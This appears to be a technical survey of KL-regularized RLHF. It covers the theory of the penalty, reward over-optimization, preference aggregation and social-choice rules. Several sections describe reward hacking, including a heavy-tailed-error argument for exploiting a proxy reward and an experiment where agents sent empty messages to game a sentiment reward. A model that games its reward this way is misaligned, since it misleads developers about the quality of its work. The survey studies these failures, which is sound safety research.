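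*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) proves that, with a KL penalty, cutting the shortfall to a tenth takes about ten times as much data, whereas the standard guarantees without a penalty require a hundred times as much. A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on this rate in general. The amount of data needed grows as the penalty weakens and also depends on coverage, meaning how well samples from the reference policy reveal the rewards of responses that other policies might favor.

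*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removes the extra coverage assumption for a system that keeps collecting feedback as it learns. Its algorithms try options whose rewards might still be high. Their total regret, measured by the penalized objective, grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Going from a thousand rounds to a million therefore about doubles the bound, while a square-root bound would grow about 32-fold.

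*Beyond RLHF* objects that guarantees of convergence to the solution of the RLHF objective are a circular justification, because they assume that the objective is the right one. It also describes a dilemma in choosing β. A regularizer should normally fade as data accumulate, but if β goes to zero, the model always gives the same answer to a prompt. If β stays fixed, the model remains biased toward the reference policy no matter how much preference data is collected.

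*Beyond RLHF* instead starts from an ideal language model and assumes that people tend to prefer whichever response that model would give more often. Under this assumption and some technical conditions, three training objectives provably approach the ideal model, and one of them is the RLHF objective with an added entropy term. This gives the training a definite target, but the assumption is questionable. Any particular long response has a tiny probability, so the assumption, taken literally, implies that people tend to prefer short responses.

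### A fixed KL budget and the best possible reward

Instead of putting a price on divergence, a developer could set a limit:

maximize E[r(x,y)] subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ ε.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) explains why the two problems are equivalent. The constrained problem is convex in the response probabilities, and the reference policy is strictly within the KL limit. These conditions give strong duality, which means that a KL penalty with the right Lagrange multiplier, β, yields the same optimal value as the limit. In the three-response example, β = 1 corresponds to a limit of 4.39 nats and β = 4 to one of 0.011 nats.

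In practice, Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a target divergence, such as 10 nats for positive sentiment. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen divergence.

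Monteiro Paes and colleagues also derive the most reward that any method can gain. For a given β, the gain over the reference policy is

β [ KL(π*‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π*) ].

In the example at β = 1, the two divergences are 4.39 and 1.32, which sum to the gain of about 5.70. Earlier work gave only an upper bound on the gain, proportional to the square root of the first divergence. The gain also equals the covariance, under the reference policy, between a response's reward and the factor exp(r/β)/Z by which its probability changes. Developers can therefore estimate the gain before training by sampling responses from the reference policy and scoring them.

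In the paper's experiments, fewer than a thousand samples per prompt were typically enough, though estimates for weak penalties converged more slowly because they can depend on rare responses. In the example, almost all of the gain at β = 1 comes from a response with a probability of one in a thousand, and a thousand samples have a 37 percent chance of missing it.

This limit is a benchmark for actual methods. The simplest is best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward, without training the language model. In the three-response example, best-of-N needs about 1,270 draws to return the unusual response 72 percent of the time. Its expected reward is then 6.0, while the exponential tilt reaches 6.4 with the same divergence. The tilt does better because it still returns the short response some of the time, which best-of-N almost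 never does.

With real language models, the difference was much smaller. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested a 1-billion-parameter model on summarization and a 7-billion-parameter model on safety. Best-of-N stayed close to the limit across the whole range of divergences. PPO, DPO and a newer reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, achieved substantially less reward at the same divergence, even after an extensive search for good settings. But at the highest divergences, best-of-N needed nearly 10,000 responses per prompt, which is impractical for a deployed system.

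Ziegler and colleagues had already found a significant gap between PPO and the optimum in 2019, and longer training largely closed it. The shortfall may therefore not be permanent, but a model trained with the penalty is not necessarily close to π*. Because π* depends on the reward the developer supplies, even a model that reaches it may not do what people wanted.

### What the formula assumes

The derivation takes as given a single numerical reward, which Zhao describes as a modeling device distinct from human values. One number per response can't represent preferences that run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, or show that raters disagreed for different reasons. The size of the reward also matters, because the formula exponentiates it. If people choose one response over another 99 percent of the time, Bradley–Terry gives a reward gap of 4.6; at 99.9 percent, the gap is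 6.9. At β = 1, this difference changes the odds between the responses tenfold, although telling the two rates apart takes thousands of comparisons. Near-unanimous choices may also reflect how obvious a difference is more than how much it matters, since people may agree as readily about a spelling mistake as about a dangerous instruction.

Under this formula, the trained model can also inherit the reference policy's mistakes. A response that the reference policy never gives will have probability zero however high its reward, and two responses with equal rewards will keep their original ratio. Suppose the reference policy repeats a popular misconception nine times as often as it gives the correct answer. If raters can't tell which is right and the reward model scores them equally, the trained model will keep the nine-to-one ratio at any β. The KL divergence doesn't measure harm, so the penalty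 for correcting this mistake would be as large as the penalty for introducing one of the same size.

Finally, the formula allows π to be any distribution, chosen separately for each prompt. A neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training it on one prompt can change its answers to others. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the network may not be able to represent π*. Even if it can, the proof that π* is optimal doesn't guarantee that training will find it, because the problem is convex in the probabilities but not in the weights.

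## What the KL penalty does not prevent

The KL penalty is partly meant to keep a language model near text on which its reward model is reliable. How well this works depends on how large the reward model's rare errors are and how much developers can trust the reference policy.

### Reward over-optimization

A language model can score higher and higher on a learned reward while its responses get worse. Measuring this over-optimization requires knowing the true quality of responses throughout training, which would take many human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against the proxies,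 using best-of-N sampling or PPO, and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score closely followed

d(a − b·d) for best-of-N, and

d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-N curve peaks at d = 2.5. That is 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples per prompt, and drawing more samples makes the chosen responses worse. Gao and colleagues picked the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to N = 60,000.

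Larger proxy models and more comparisons improved gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. In the PPO runs, however, the KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect on it as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

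Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much divergence a given amount of data can support. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a fraction p of the responses relevant. They prove that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the gain in true reward is at most

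σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1 percent, the logarithm is 8.7, so a KL budget above 8.7 nats can't raise the bound past 4.2σ. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the useful budget to only 11 nats and the bound to 4.7σ. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies, a law of this form explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the gold score.

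Both studies treat the gold model as the truth. They measure how much a proxy loses by learning from limited data, but not the mistakes people make when comparing responses.

### Rare but enormous errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines the proxy reward as the true utility plus an error. Its results depend on the error's tail, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. A tail is heavy if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. A normal distribution has a light tail.

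Suppose the reference policy produces responses with an error of size t with probability t⁻². A new policy raises their probability to t^(−1/2) and otherwise behaves as before:

| Error size t | Reference probability | New probability | Gain in proxy reward | KL cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 | 10 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 | 100 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.02 |

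As the error grows, the policy gains more reward while diverging less from the reference policy. A penalty coefficient β of 780 would be enough to outweigh the second policy's gain, but the third would need a β of about 50,000, so no fixed coefficient works for every t. True utility need not rise, since the favored responses may be no better than average. Kwa and colleagues prove that any heavy-tailed reward allows policies with arbitrarily high expected reward and arbitrarily little divergence. If true utility has a light tail, its average under such policies can't rise appreciably above the reference policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

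The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. A model that produces a response once in 100 million attempts will rarely learn from its reward. Real responses also have a maximum length, so their rewards are bounded, and the argument matters only if the largest errors are still enormous. Developers could cap the reward, but this can create a new specification gap. For instance, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would receive the same penalty for every loss beyond the cap, however large.

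The outlook is much better if the error and the true utility are independent and both have light tails. Kwa and colleagues prove that if utility also has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise expected utility without limit. For example, suppose both follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The best policy raises the average of each by 1/β, so at β = 0.5 the average proxy reward rises by 4, and half of that increase is true utility.

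To see which case is realistic, they tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The rewards of randomly sampled text looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random tokens. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored unusually highly. If 1 percent of responses used the highest-scoring sequence, the KL divergence would rise by about 13 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the space, so it can't rule out larger errors.

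These findings seem to conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, who saw gold scores fall, because independent light-tailed errors should not cause a decline. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly, but adds a normal error with standard deviation 2 to responses within one standard deviation of average quality. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but a score of 10 is far more likely to come from a mediocre response with a large error than from an exceptional one. Selecting for ever-higher scores therefore selects mediocre responses. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked.

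### Staying close to an imitator

The penalty is also only as good as its reference policy, which for a language model is usually an imitator of human text. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen et al., 2024) shows that a policy that stays close to an imitator of a trusted person can still behave very differently from that person.

Suppose the person would never take some action, but the imitator is uncertain and gives it a probability of 1 percent. The KL divergence of the person's behavior from the imitator's is only 0.01 nats, so the imitator is accurate by the usual measure. An agent that takes the action 10 percent of the time has a KL divergence of 0.14 nats from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the person.

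The problem is worst in unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues analyze an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about the person and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Each hypothesis has a variant that makes the same predictions until some new kind of event happens, and then predicts that the person will single-mindedly pursue the agent's reward. If the variant's program is 20 bits longer, it starts with 2⁻²⁰ times the original's weight, and data from before the event can't change that ratio. An agent can wait for the event and pursue near-maximal reward from then on, with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 20 bits, or 14 nats. More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

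This imitator is impossible to build, so Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text. An agent played a teacher in a conversation with Mixtral, which played the student. The agent was rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral was also the reference policy, and the agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

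The agents, acting as the teacher, learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few empty messages, because after those Mixtral also predicted more of them. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, preferred the untrained model's conversations to those of the 10-nat agents 85 percent of the time, and to those of the 20-nat agents 89 percent of the time. In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, empty messages were at least as frequent, so a low average KL divergence per token did not prevent them.

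Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If so, the agents were more than 10 nats from the people Mixtral imitates, even when they were within 10 nats of Mixtral. The experiment supports the idea that an agent can switch an imitator to a simple, unusual behavior with little KL divergence, but it doesn't test the theory's claim that reward-maximizing behavior is simple in general.

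The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the person and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of the models assigns it. Suppose one model predicts a reply with probability 0.9 and silence with 0.1, and another predicts a reply with 0.8 and a question with 0.2. The pessimistic imitator assigns 0.8 to the reply and zero to the other two actions. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks for help.

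With high probability, the set includes the true model of the person, so the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. Any agent within a KL budget of the imitator is then within the same budget of the person. The imitator also needs less and less help over time. But the exact method is intractable and nobody knows how to approximate it well, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. Keeping an agent close to human behavior may also prevent it from finding better-than-human solutions.

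The pessimistic imitator can rule out actions completely because, under a KL penalty, an action with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability. Other measures lack this property. For example, limiting the total change in probability to one percentage point would let an agent take a forbidden action 1 percent of the time. But ordinary language models give every possible response some probability, so this property excludes none of their responses.

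### Low average error and high regret

A natural response is to train a more accurate reward model. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) studies when accuracy is enough. The paper calls a data distribution safe if every reward model whose average error on it is at most ε leads to a policy with regret below some limit L, where regret runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

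If the data cover every state and action, a small enough average error ε is always safe, but the required ε is proportional to the probability of the rarest state-action pair in the data. If that probability is one in a million and L is 0.1, ε must be below about 7 × 10⁻⁸ of the reward's range, even in the most favorable case. Fluri and colleagues prove that this requirement is within a factor of √2 of the best possible.

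For any fixed ε, some data distributions are unsafe. A reward model can be right almost everywhere and badly wrong about a policy that the data hardly cover, and optimization will then favor that policy. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri describes a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. Its reward model may have learned to penalize ordinary harmful answers but not ones with a cat emoji in place of every space. Collecting data on that style would still leave other styles uncovered. If ε is 1 percent and there are 100 harmful policies that have no states and actions in common, no data distribution can give each of them more than 1 percent of its weight, so every distribution is unsafe.

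With a KL penalty, full coverage and a low enough error guarantee that the trained policy has less regret than the reference policy, unless the reference policy is already optimal for the regularized true reward. But for a fixed error, RLHF with this penalty is still unsafe if every prompt has a bad response that is sufficiently rare under the reference policy. Suppose such a response has a reference probability of one in a billion and a learned reward of 25, while all other responses score 0. At β = 1, the policy that maximizes the penalized learned reward gives the bad response 99 percent of the time. If the comparisons come from the reference policy, only about one in 500 million includes this response, so its wrong reward barely affects the measured error. Limiting the KL divergence to 10 nats would still let the model give the bad response about half of the time.

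These worst-case results don't estimate how likely training is to produce such a reward model. Fluri and colleagues expect deep learning to do better than the worst case, and they consider the results weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an inequality that helps to explain both this result and the heavy-tail problem. In its simplest form,

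E_π[error] ≤ KL(π‖π_ref) + log E_ref[exp(error)],

where "error" is the absolute difference between the learned and true rewards. A small KL divergence therefore limits the error only if the last term is small. That term depends on the exponential of the error, so very rare mistakes can dominate it. In the one-in-a-billion example, if the response's true reward is 0, the average error under the reference policy is 25 billionths, but the last term is 4.3. If the error is heavy-tailed, the term is infinite.

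### Loss of diversity

Many questions have several good answers, but models trained with reinforcement learning often end up giving only one. This is easiest to study when a program marks each answer right or wrong. Every mixture of right answers then has the same expected reward, so the reward does not favor variety. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that, in a simplified setting, models trained with either of two common algorithms and no KL penalty end up giving a single answer with probability 1 if the learning steps are small enough.

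Researchers disagree about whether the penalty prevents this collapse or contributes to it. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the collapse to maximizing expected reward. Suppose two right answers have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and a wrong one has 0.2. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.2, meaning it scores 0.2 above the average, but training reinforces an answer in proportion to its probability times its advantage. The first answer is reinforced by 0.10 and the second by 0.06, so the gap between them grows. On this view, a KL penalty counteracts the collapse but doesn't remove its cause.

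Sinha and colleagues instead divide each answer's reward by its frequency, so that training settles when each answer's probability is proportional to its reward. This keeps both right answers, but it would also keep an answer that earned half as much reward as either, at half the probability.

*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) attributes mode collapse to the usual form of the penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), known as reverse KL. If the reference policy gives two right answers equally often, a policy that drops one of them incurs a penalty of only 0.69 nats. Under forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), the penalty would be infinite. In the paper's experiments, models trained with reverse KL used one style of solution, while models trained with forward KL used several. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) also attributes collapse to minimizing reverse KL.

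But even a penalty of 0.69 nats favors keeping both answers, and the exact optimum of the penalized objective preserves their ratio. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, explains how collapse can still occur. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference policy with its wrong answers removed. If the reference policy gives three right answers with probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, their probabilities in the limit are 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. A neural network may be unable to represent this distribution, and training then has to produce a different one, which may be collapsed.

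Dymetman compares two such candidates. One is right 93 percent of the time and keeps the three answers in their original proportions. The other is right 98 percent of the time but gives the same answer 88 percent of the time. The second candidate's expected reward is 0.05 higher, but it diverges from the reference policy by an extra 0.78 nats, so it scores higher on the penalized objective when β is below about 0.06. The penalty still counts against the loss of diversity, but when β is small it is too weak to offset a slight gain in accuracy.

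A larger β can reduce how many problems the model learns to solve. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) used a small language model to compare a β of 0.3 with replay, which retrains the model on correct solutions it found earlier. On a task called PantryPlan, where the initial model's answers were already varied, the KL penalty gave a diversity score of 0.93, compared with 0.56 for replay, and the model solved slightly more problems within eight attempts. On a task called MathIR, the penalty gave a diversity score of 0.10, compared with 0.04 for replay, but the model solved only 21 percent of problems, compared with 82 percent for replay. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) likewise concludes that the penalty preserves useful diversity when the initial model is capable and can hold back learning when it is weak.

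### Training without the penalty

Some recent methods for training reasoning models omit the penalty. Dymetman cites Liu and colleagues (2025) and Yu and colleagues (2025), who argue that it is too conservative for models that write long chains of reasoning. Such models may need to move far from their initial behavior. When a program checks the answers, there is also no learned reward model that could misjudge unfamiliar text, though the checker may still have loopholes.

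Other recipes include a penalty that doesn't work as written. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) points out that an accurate estimate of the KL divergence can still give the wrong gradient, which is the direction in which training adjusts the model. The usual estimate is the log ratio of the two policies' probabilities. Adding it to the training loss has no effect on average, because its expected gradient is zero. The popular algorithm GRPO adds a different estimate, which pushes the model in a direction that doesn't match the stated objective.

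Subtracting the log ratio from the reward, as in the RLHF method described earlier, gives the correct gradient when the model trains on its own current outputs. In tests with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, this version led to better results than other versions on mathematics, which the models were trained on, and also on science questions outside their training. Some of the other versions made training unstable. Experiments on the KL penalty may therefore disagree partly because they used different versions of it.

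### Other ways to limit the damage

One alternative is the chi-squared divergence, Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y) − 1, which grows much faster than KL when a rare response becomes common. In the heavy-tail example, the chi-squared divergence is about 10,000 for the policy that exploits errors of 10,000 and about 1,000,000 for the one that exploits errors of 1,000,000. The penalty therefore increases with the size of the exploited error, whereas under KL it decreases.

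The guarantee follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The average reward error can rise by at most its standard deviation under the reference policy times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. With a standard deviation of 1 and a divergence of 4, it can rise by at most 2. The bound requires the error to have a finite variance, which is a weaker condition than the finite exponential average required by the KL bound. Very rare errors can still make the variance hard to estimate from samples.

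A quantilizer instead caps the density ratio, so no response becomes more than C times as likely as under the reference policy. For example, it might take the top 1 percent of the reference policy's responses by proxy reward and pick one at random, which gives C = 100. Expected harm of any kind is then at most 100 times what the reference policy would cause. If the reference policy gives a dangerous response one time in a million, the quantilizer does so at most one time in 10,000, however wrong the proxy is.

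The cap limits excellent responses as much as harmful ones. In the three-response example from the previous section, the unusual response has a reference probability of 0.001, so this quantilizer could give it at most 10 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the KL optimum at β = 1. The cap also has to apply to the whole response rather than to each token, because a ratio of 1.1 on each of 100 tokens would allow a total ratio of nearly 14,000. If the reference policy is a learned imitator, the guarantee limits harm to a multiple of the imitator's rate, which may be higher than the trusted person's.

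Distributionally robust training changes the objective instead of limiting how far the policy moves. It optimizes for the worst case among all rewards within some distance δ of the learned one. Wang and colleagues minimize the worst-case regret, measured in units of reward. Suppose three responses have learned rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and their absolute errors add up to at most 2. A policy that always gives the first response has a worst-case regret of 1, because the second response's true reward could be 4. Giving the first response 75 percent of the time and the second 25 percent lowers the worst-case regret to 0.75, the lowest possible value.

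This guarantee holds only if the true reward lies within δ of the learned one. Choosing a very large δ doesn't solve this, because the solution then approaches a uniform distribution over all possible responses, most of which are gibberish. Wang and colleagues instead increase δ as the model's KL divergence from its starting point grows. Their method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. Standard robust training, which maximizes the worst-case reward, reached only 0.79 because it was too pessimistic.

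## Combining many people's preferences by minimizing a convex loss

The methods in the previous section assume that each response has one true reward and that the learned reward is partly wrong. When people disagree about which response is better, there is no single true reward, and a reward fitted to everyone's comparisons is a compromise. In the simplest case, finding the best fit is a convex problem that a solver can handle reliably. But the best fit can rank responses in a way that most people, or even all of them, would reject.

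### Preference fitting as logistic regression

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum w·φ(y) of fixed features of a response y, such as its length or the outputs of a language model's last layer. The Bradley–Terry loss is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, applied to reward differences. It is convex in the rewards, and because this reward is linear in w, the loss is also convex in w, as is its sum over many comparisons. If the only feature is whether a response contains an example, and people prefer the response with one 75 percent of the time, the best weight is ln 3, or about 1.1.

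Because the problem is convex, training can't get stuck at a poor local optimum, and standard algorithms have known bounds on the number of steps they need. If the best fit is poor, the cause must be the features, the data or the Bradley–Terry assumption. Training a neural network that learns its own features comes with none of these guarantees.

Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, apply this idea to language models. Their method, COALA, leaves the language model unchanged and uses its last hidden layer as features, which for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model means 4,096 numbers. It trains a small two-layer network on these features in two stages:

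- The first stage trains both layers to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. This is normally a nonconvex problem, but it has a convex equivalent that lists every pattern in which the hidden units can be on or off across the data. There are far too many patterns to list, so COALA samples some of them.
- The second stage freezes the first layer and adjusts only the last weights.

The main proposition concerns the second stage, where the loss is log(1 + exp(γ − b·s·(w·h))). Here h is the output of the frozen first layer, w is the last weights, s is a label of +1 or −1, and b and γ are positive constants. This is logistic regression again, so the loss is convex in w. The proof treats "preferred" and "rejected" as the two outcomes of one event, so their probabilities sum to 1. A language model's probabilities for two texts generally don't sum to 1, and Feng and Pilanci make clear that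 their result concerns preference probabilities, not text probabilities.

The convex part of COALA is training a scorer. To write text, the unchanged language model proposes likely next tokens, and every five tokens the scores shift probability toward the better candidates. No theorem covers the quality of the resulting text. Generation also takes more computation, because the language model has to process each candidate before the scorer can rate it.

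Training with COALA used one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory, while the competing methods each used a 40 GB A100. For Llama 8B on a dataset of tutoring conversations, COALA needed 17.6 percent as much computation as DPO. In the table comparing the two methods, the AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-adjusted win rates for Llama 8B against GPT-4, judged by another GPT-4 model. The human figures are the share of choices each method won when 107 people picked the best of four methods' answers.

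| Training data | AlpacaEval 2, COALA | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | Human choices, COALA | Human choices, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | 40.9% | 40.7% | 39.1% | 28.8% |
| Movie reviews | 27.6% | 21.8% | 42.7% | 24.8% |
| General instructions | 20.6% | 18.9% | – | – |

COALA did at least as well as DPO in these tests, though the confidence intervals for the human choices on tutoring overlap. On another benchmark, MT-Bench, a Mistral model trained with COALA on the tutoring data scored 6.9, compared with 8.1 for the same model with only supervised fine-tuning.

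The quality of the features and labels limits how good even a global optimum can be. With Llama 8B, the first-stage classifier was right 90 percent of the time on movie reviews but only 58 percent of the time on general instructions, where guessing would get about 50 percent. Feng and Pilanci acknowledge that frozen features may lack the information needed to tell some responses apart. The tutoring data labels the tutor's immediate reply as preferred and its next reply, to a later question, as rejected, so these labels don't come from people.

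### One reward for people who disagree

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what happens when a Bradley–Terry model is fit to conflicting preferences. With unlimited data and a separate reward for each response, the fitted model ranks responses by their Borda score, an old voting measure. This score is the probability that a random person prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative.

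*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colors. Two of them rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Across all pairwise comparisons, red gets 7 votes, blue 6 and green 2. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. These rewards imply that people prefer red to blue 58 percent of the time, although only two of the five do. If green, which nobody ranks first, were removed, blue would get the highest reward because three of the five people prefer it to red.

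Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider this a failure because the majority's favorite loses. But Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda favors broadly acceptable responses, and nobody ranks red last. The classic objection to Borda is that it can favor bland responses over ones that some people love and others dislike.

Near-duplicates make the result depend on how developers collect responses. Adding close copies of green would increase red's lead, because all five people prefer red to green but only three prefer blue to green. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy from Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to responses that are similar to many others. The weighted loss is still convex, but someone has to decide how to measure similarity.

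### Failing to respect unanimous preferences

A real reward model can't give each response a separate reward, because it has to score responses that nobody has compared. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case, in which each person ranks the responses by a linear reward with their own private weights. A rule then has to combine these rankings into one that some linear reward can produce. The paper considers two main requirements:

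- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one response to another, so does the combined ranking.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some linear reward produces a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule chooses that ranking.

Ge and colleagues prove that minimizing a convex loss over everyone's comparisons can violate both. The theorem covers any convex loss that never decreases as the rejected response's score rises relative to the preferred one's, and that can fall below its value when the two scores are equal. This includes the logistic, hinge and exponential losses.

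Their proof uses three pairs of nearly identical responses. In a version with concrete numbers, two people rank the responses a, a′, b, b′, c′, c, from best to worst, and a third ranks them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. Weights of (1, 3) produce the first ranking and weights of (−1, 0) produce the second. (The paper gives (1, 1) for the first, but those weights would put c above c′.) Logistic regression then finds best weights of about 0.42 and 0.09:

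| Response | Features | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 0.93 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 0.89 |
| b | (1, 1) | 0.51 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 0.47 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | −0.04 |

All three people prefer c′ to c, but the fitted reward ranks c higher. This violates Pareto optimality. It also violates majority consistency, because two of the three people share the first ranking, which a linear reward could produce.

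The error occurs because c and c′ are so similar that their order barely affects the loss. Each person's loss on this pair is 0.71, and a tie would lower it only to 0.69. Ranking c′ above c would require the second weight to be more than twice the first, which would worsen the fit on pairs that differ much more. The general proof starts with copies identical to the originals, so only a, b and c determine the best weights. Moving the copies slightly apart changes the best weights only slightly, so c still ranks above c′.

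Halpern and colleagues point out that the fit respects unanimity when each response has its own reward. The failure comes from sharing a few weights among all responses, which also allows the reward to generalize. They cite work by Hollender and Kraiczy that extends the result to richer families of reward functions.

One possible fix is to penalize only disagreements with the majority on each pair. This guarantees majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues prove that no linear rule based only on majority preferences can guarantee Pareto optimality. They propose a rule that satisfies both, called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It scores each response by how many others it beats in a majority vote, then fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the highest-scoring remaining response that a linear reward function could rank there without changing the places already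 filled or contradicting a unanimous preference.

Each check is a linear program that tests whether some weights w satisfy w·φ(x) ≥ w·φ(y) + 1 whenever x must rank above y. Ranking 100 responses takes at most 5,050 checks. In the example, the rule returns the majority's ranking.

Ge and colleagues offer the rule as a way of thinking about current methods and don't claim that it outperforms them. Using it requires knowing, for every pair of responses, which one the majority prefers and whether the preference is unanimous. Developers would have to estimate this from a few comparisons per person. The rule also determines only the order of responses, while the best policy under a KL penalty depends on the sizes of the rewards too.

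### A mixture of responses that no rival beats

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) replace the reward with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how likely a random person is to prefer the first. They then aim to train a policy whose responses do at least as well, on average, as any rival policy's. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to produce the preferred response.

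For a finite list of responses, the problem is a linear program. Let M(y,z) be the share of people who prefer y to z minus the share who prefer z to y. The program is:

maximize v,

subject to Σ π(y) M(y,z) ≥ v for every response z, summed over y,

and Σ π(y) = 1, with π(y) ≥ 0 for every y.

The best v is always 0, because no policy can do better than tie with itself. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that the solution is a maximal lottery, a known voting rule that picks the winner at random with carefully chosen probabilities. In the five-person example, it always returns blue, which beats each of the other colors by three votes to two.

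The difference from a reward is clearest when preferences run in a circle. Suppose there are three groups of equal size:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | Blue | Green |
| 2 | Green | Red | Blue |
| 3 | Blue | Green | Red |

Suppose two-thirds of people prefer red to blue, two-thirds prefer blue to green, and two-thirds prefer green to red. Each color wins one comparison and loses the other by the same margin, so a fitted Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same reward. The model then predicts an even split on every pair, although the actual split is always two to one. With equal rewards, KL-regularized training leaves the reference policy unchanged, even if that policy strongly favors one color.

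In the linear program, the constraints for rivals red, blue and green are:

(π(green) − π(blue)) / 3 ≥ v

(π(red) − π(green)) / 3 ≥ v

(π(blue) − π(red)) / 3 ≥ v

The left sides sum to zero, so v can't be positive, and v = 0 requires all three probabilities to be equal. The policy therefore gives each color one-third of the time. If group 1 grows to 34 percent of the population and the others shrink to 33 percent each, the probabilities become 34 percent for red, 32 percent for blue and 34 percent for green. A policy that maximized the Bradley–Terry reward would switch to always answering "red".

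This mixture reflects the disagreement without resolving it, since each group gets its favorite color a third of the time and its least favorite just as often. Halpern and colleagues report that exact copies of a response don't affect a maximal lottery, but near-copies can, no matter how close they are.

Nobody can list all the responses of a language model, so Munos and colleagues train the model against a blend of its current and initial versions, with a KL penalty. They prove that the method converges when the policy is a table of probabilities, but not when it is a neural network. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, show that the equilibrium with a KL penalty satisfies

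π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y beats π) / β).

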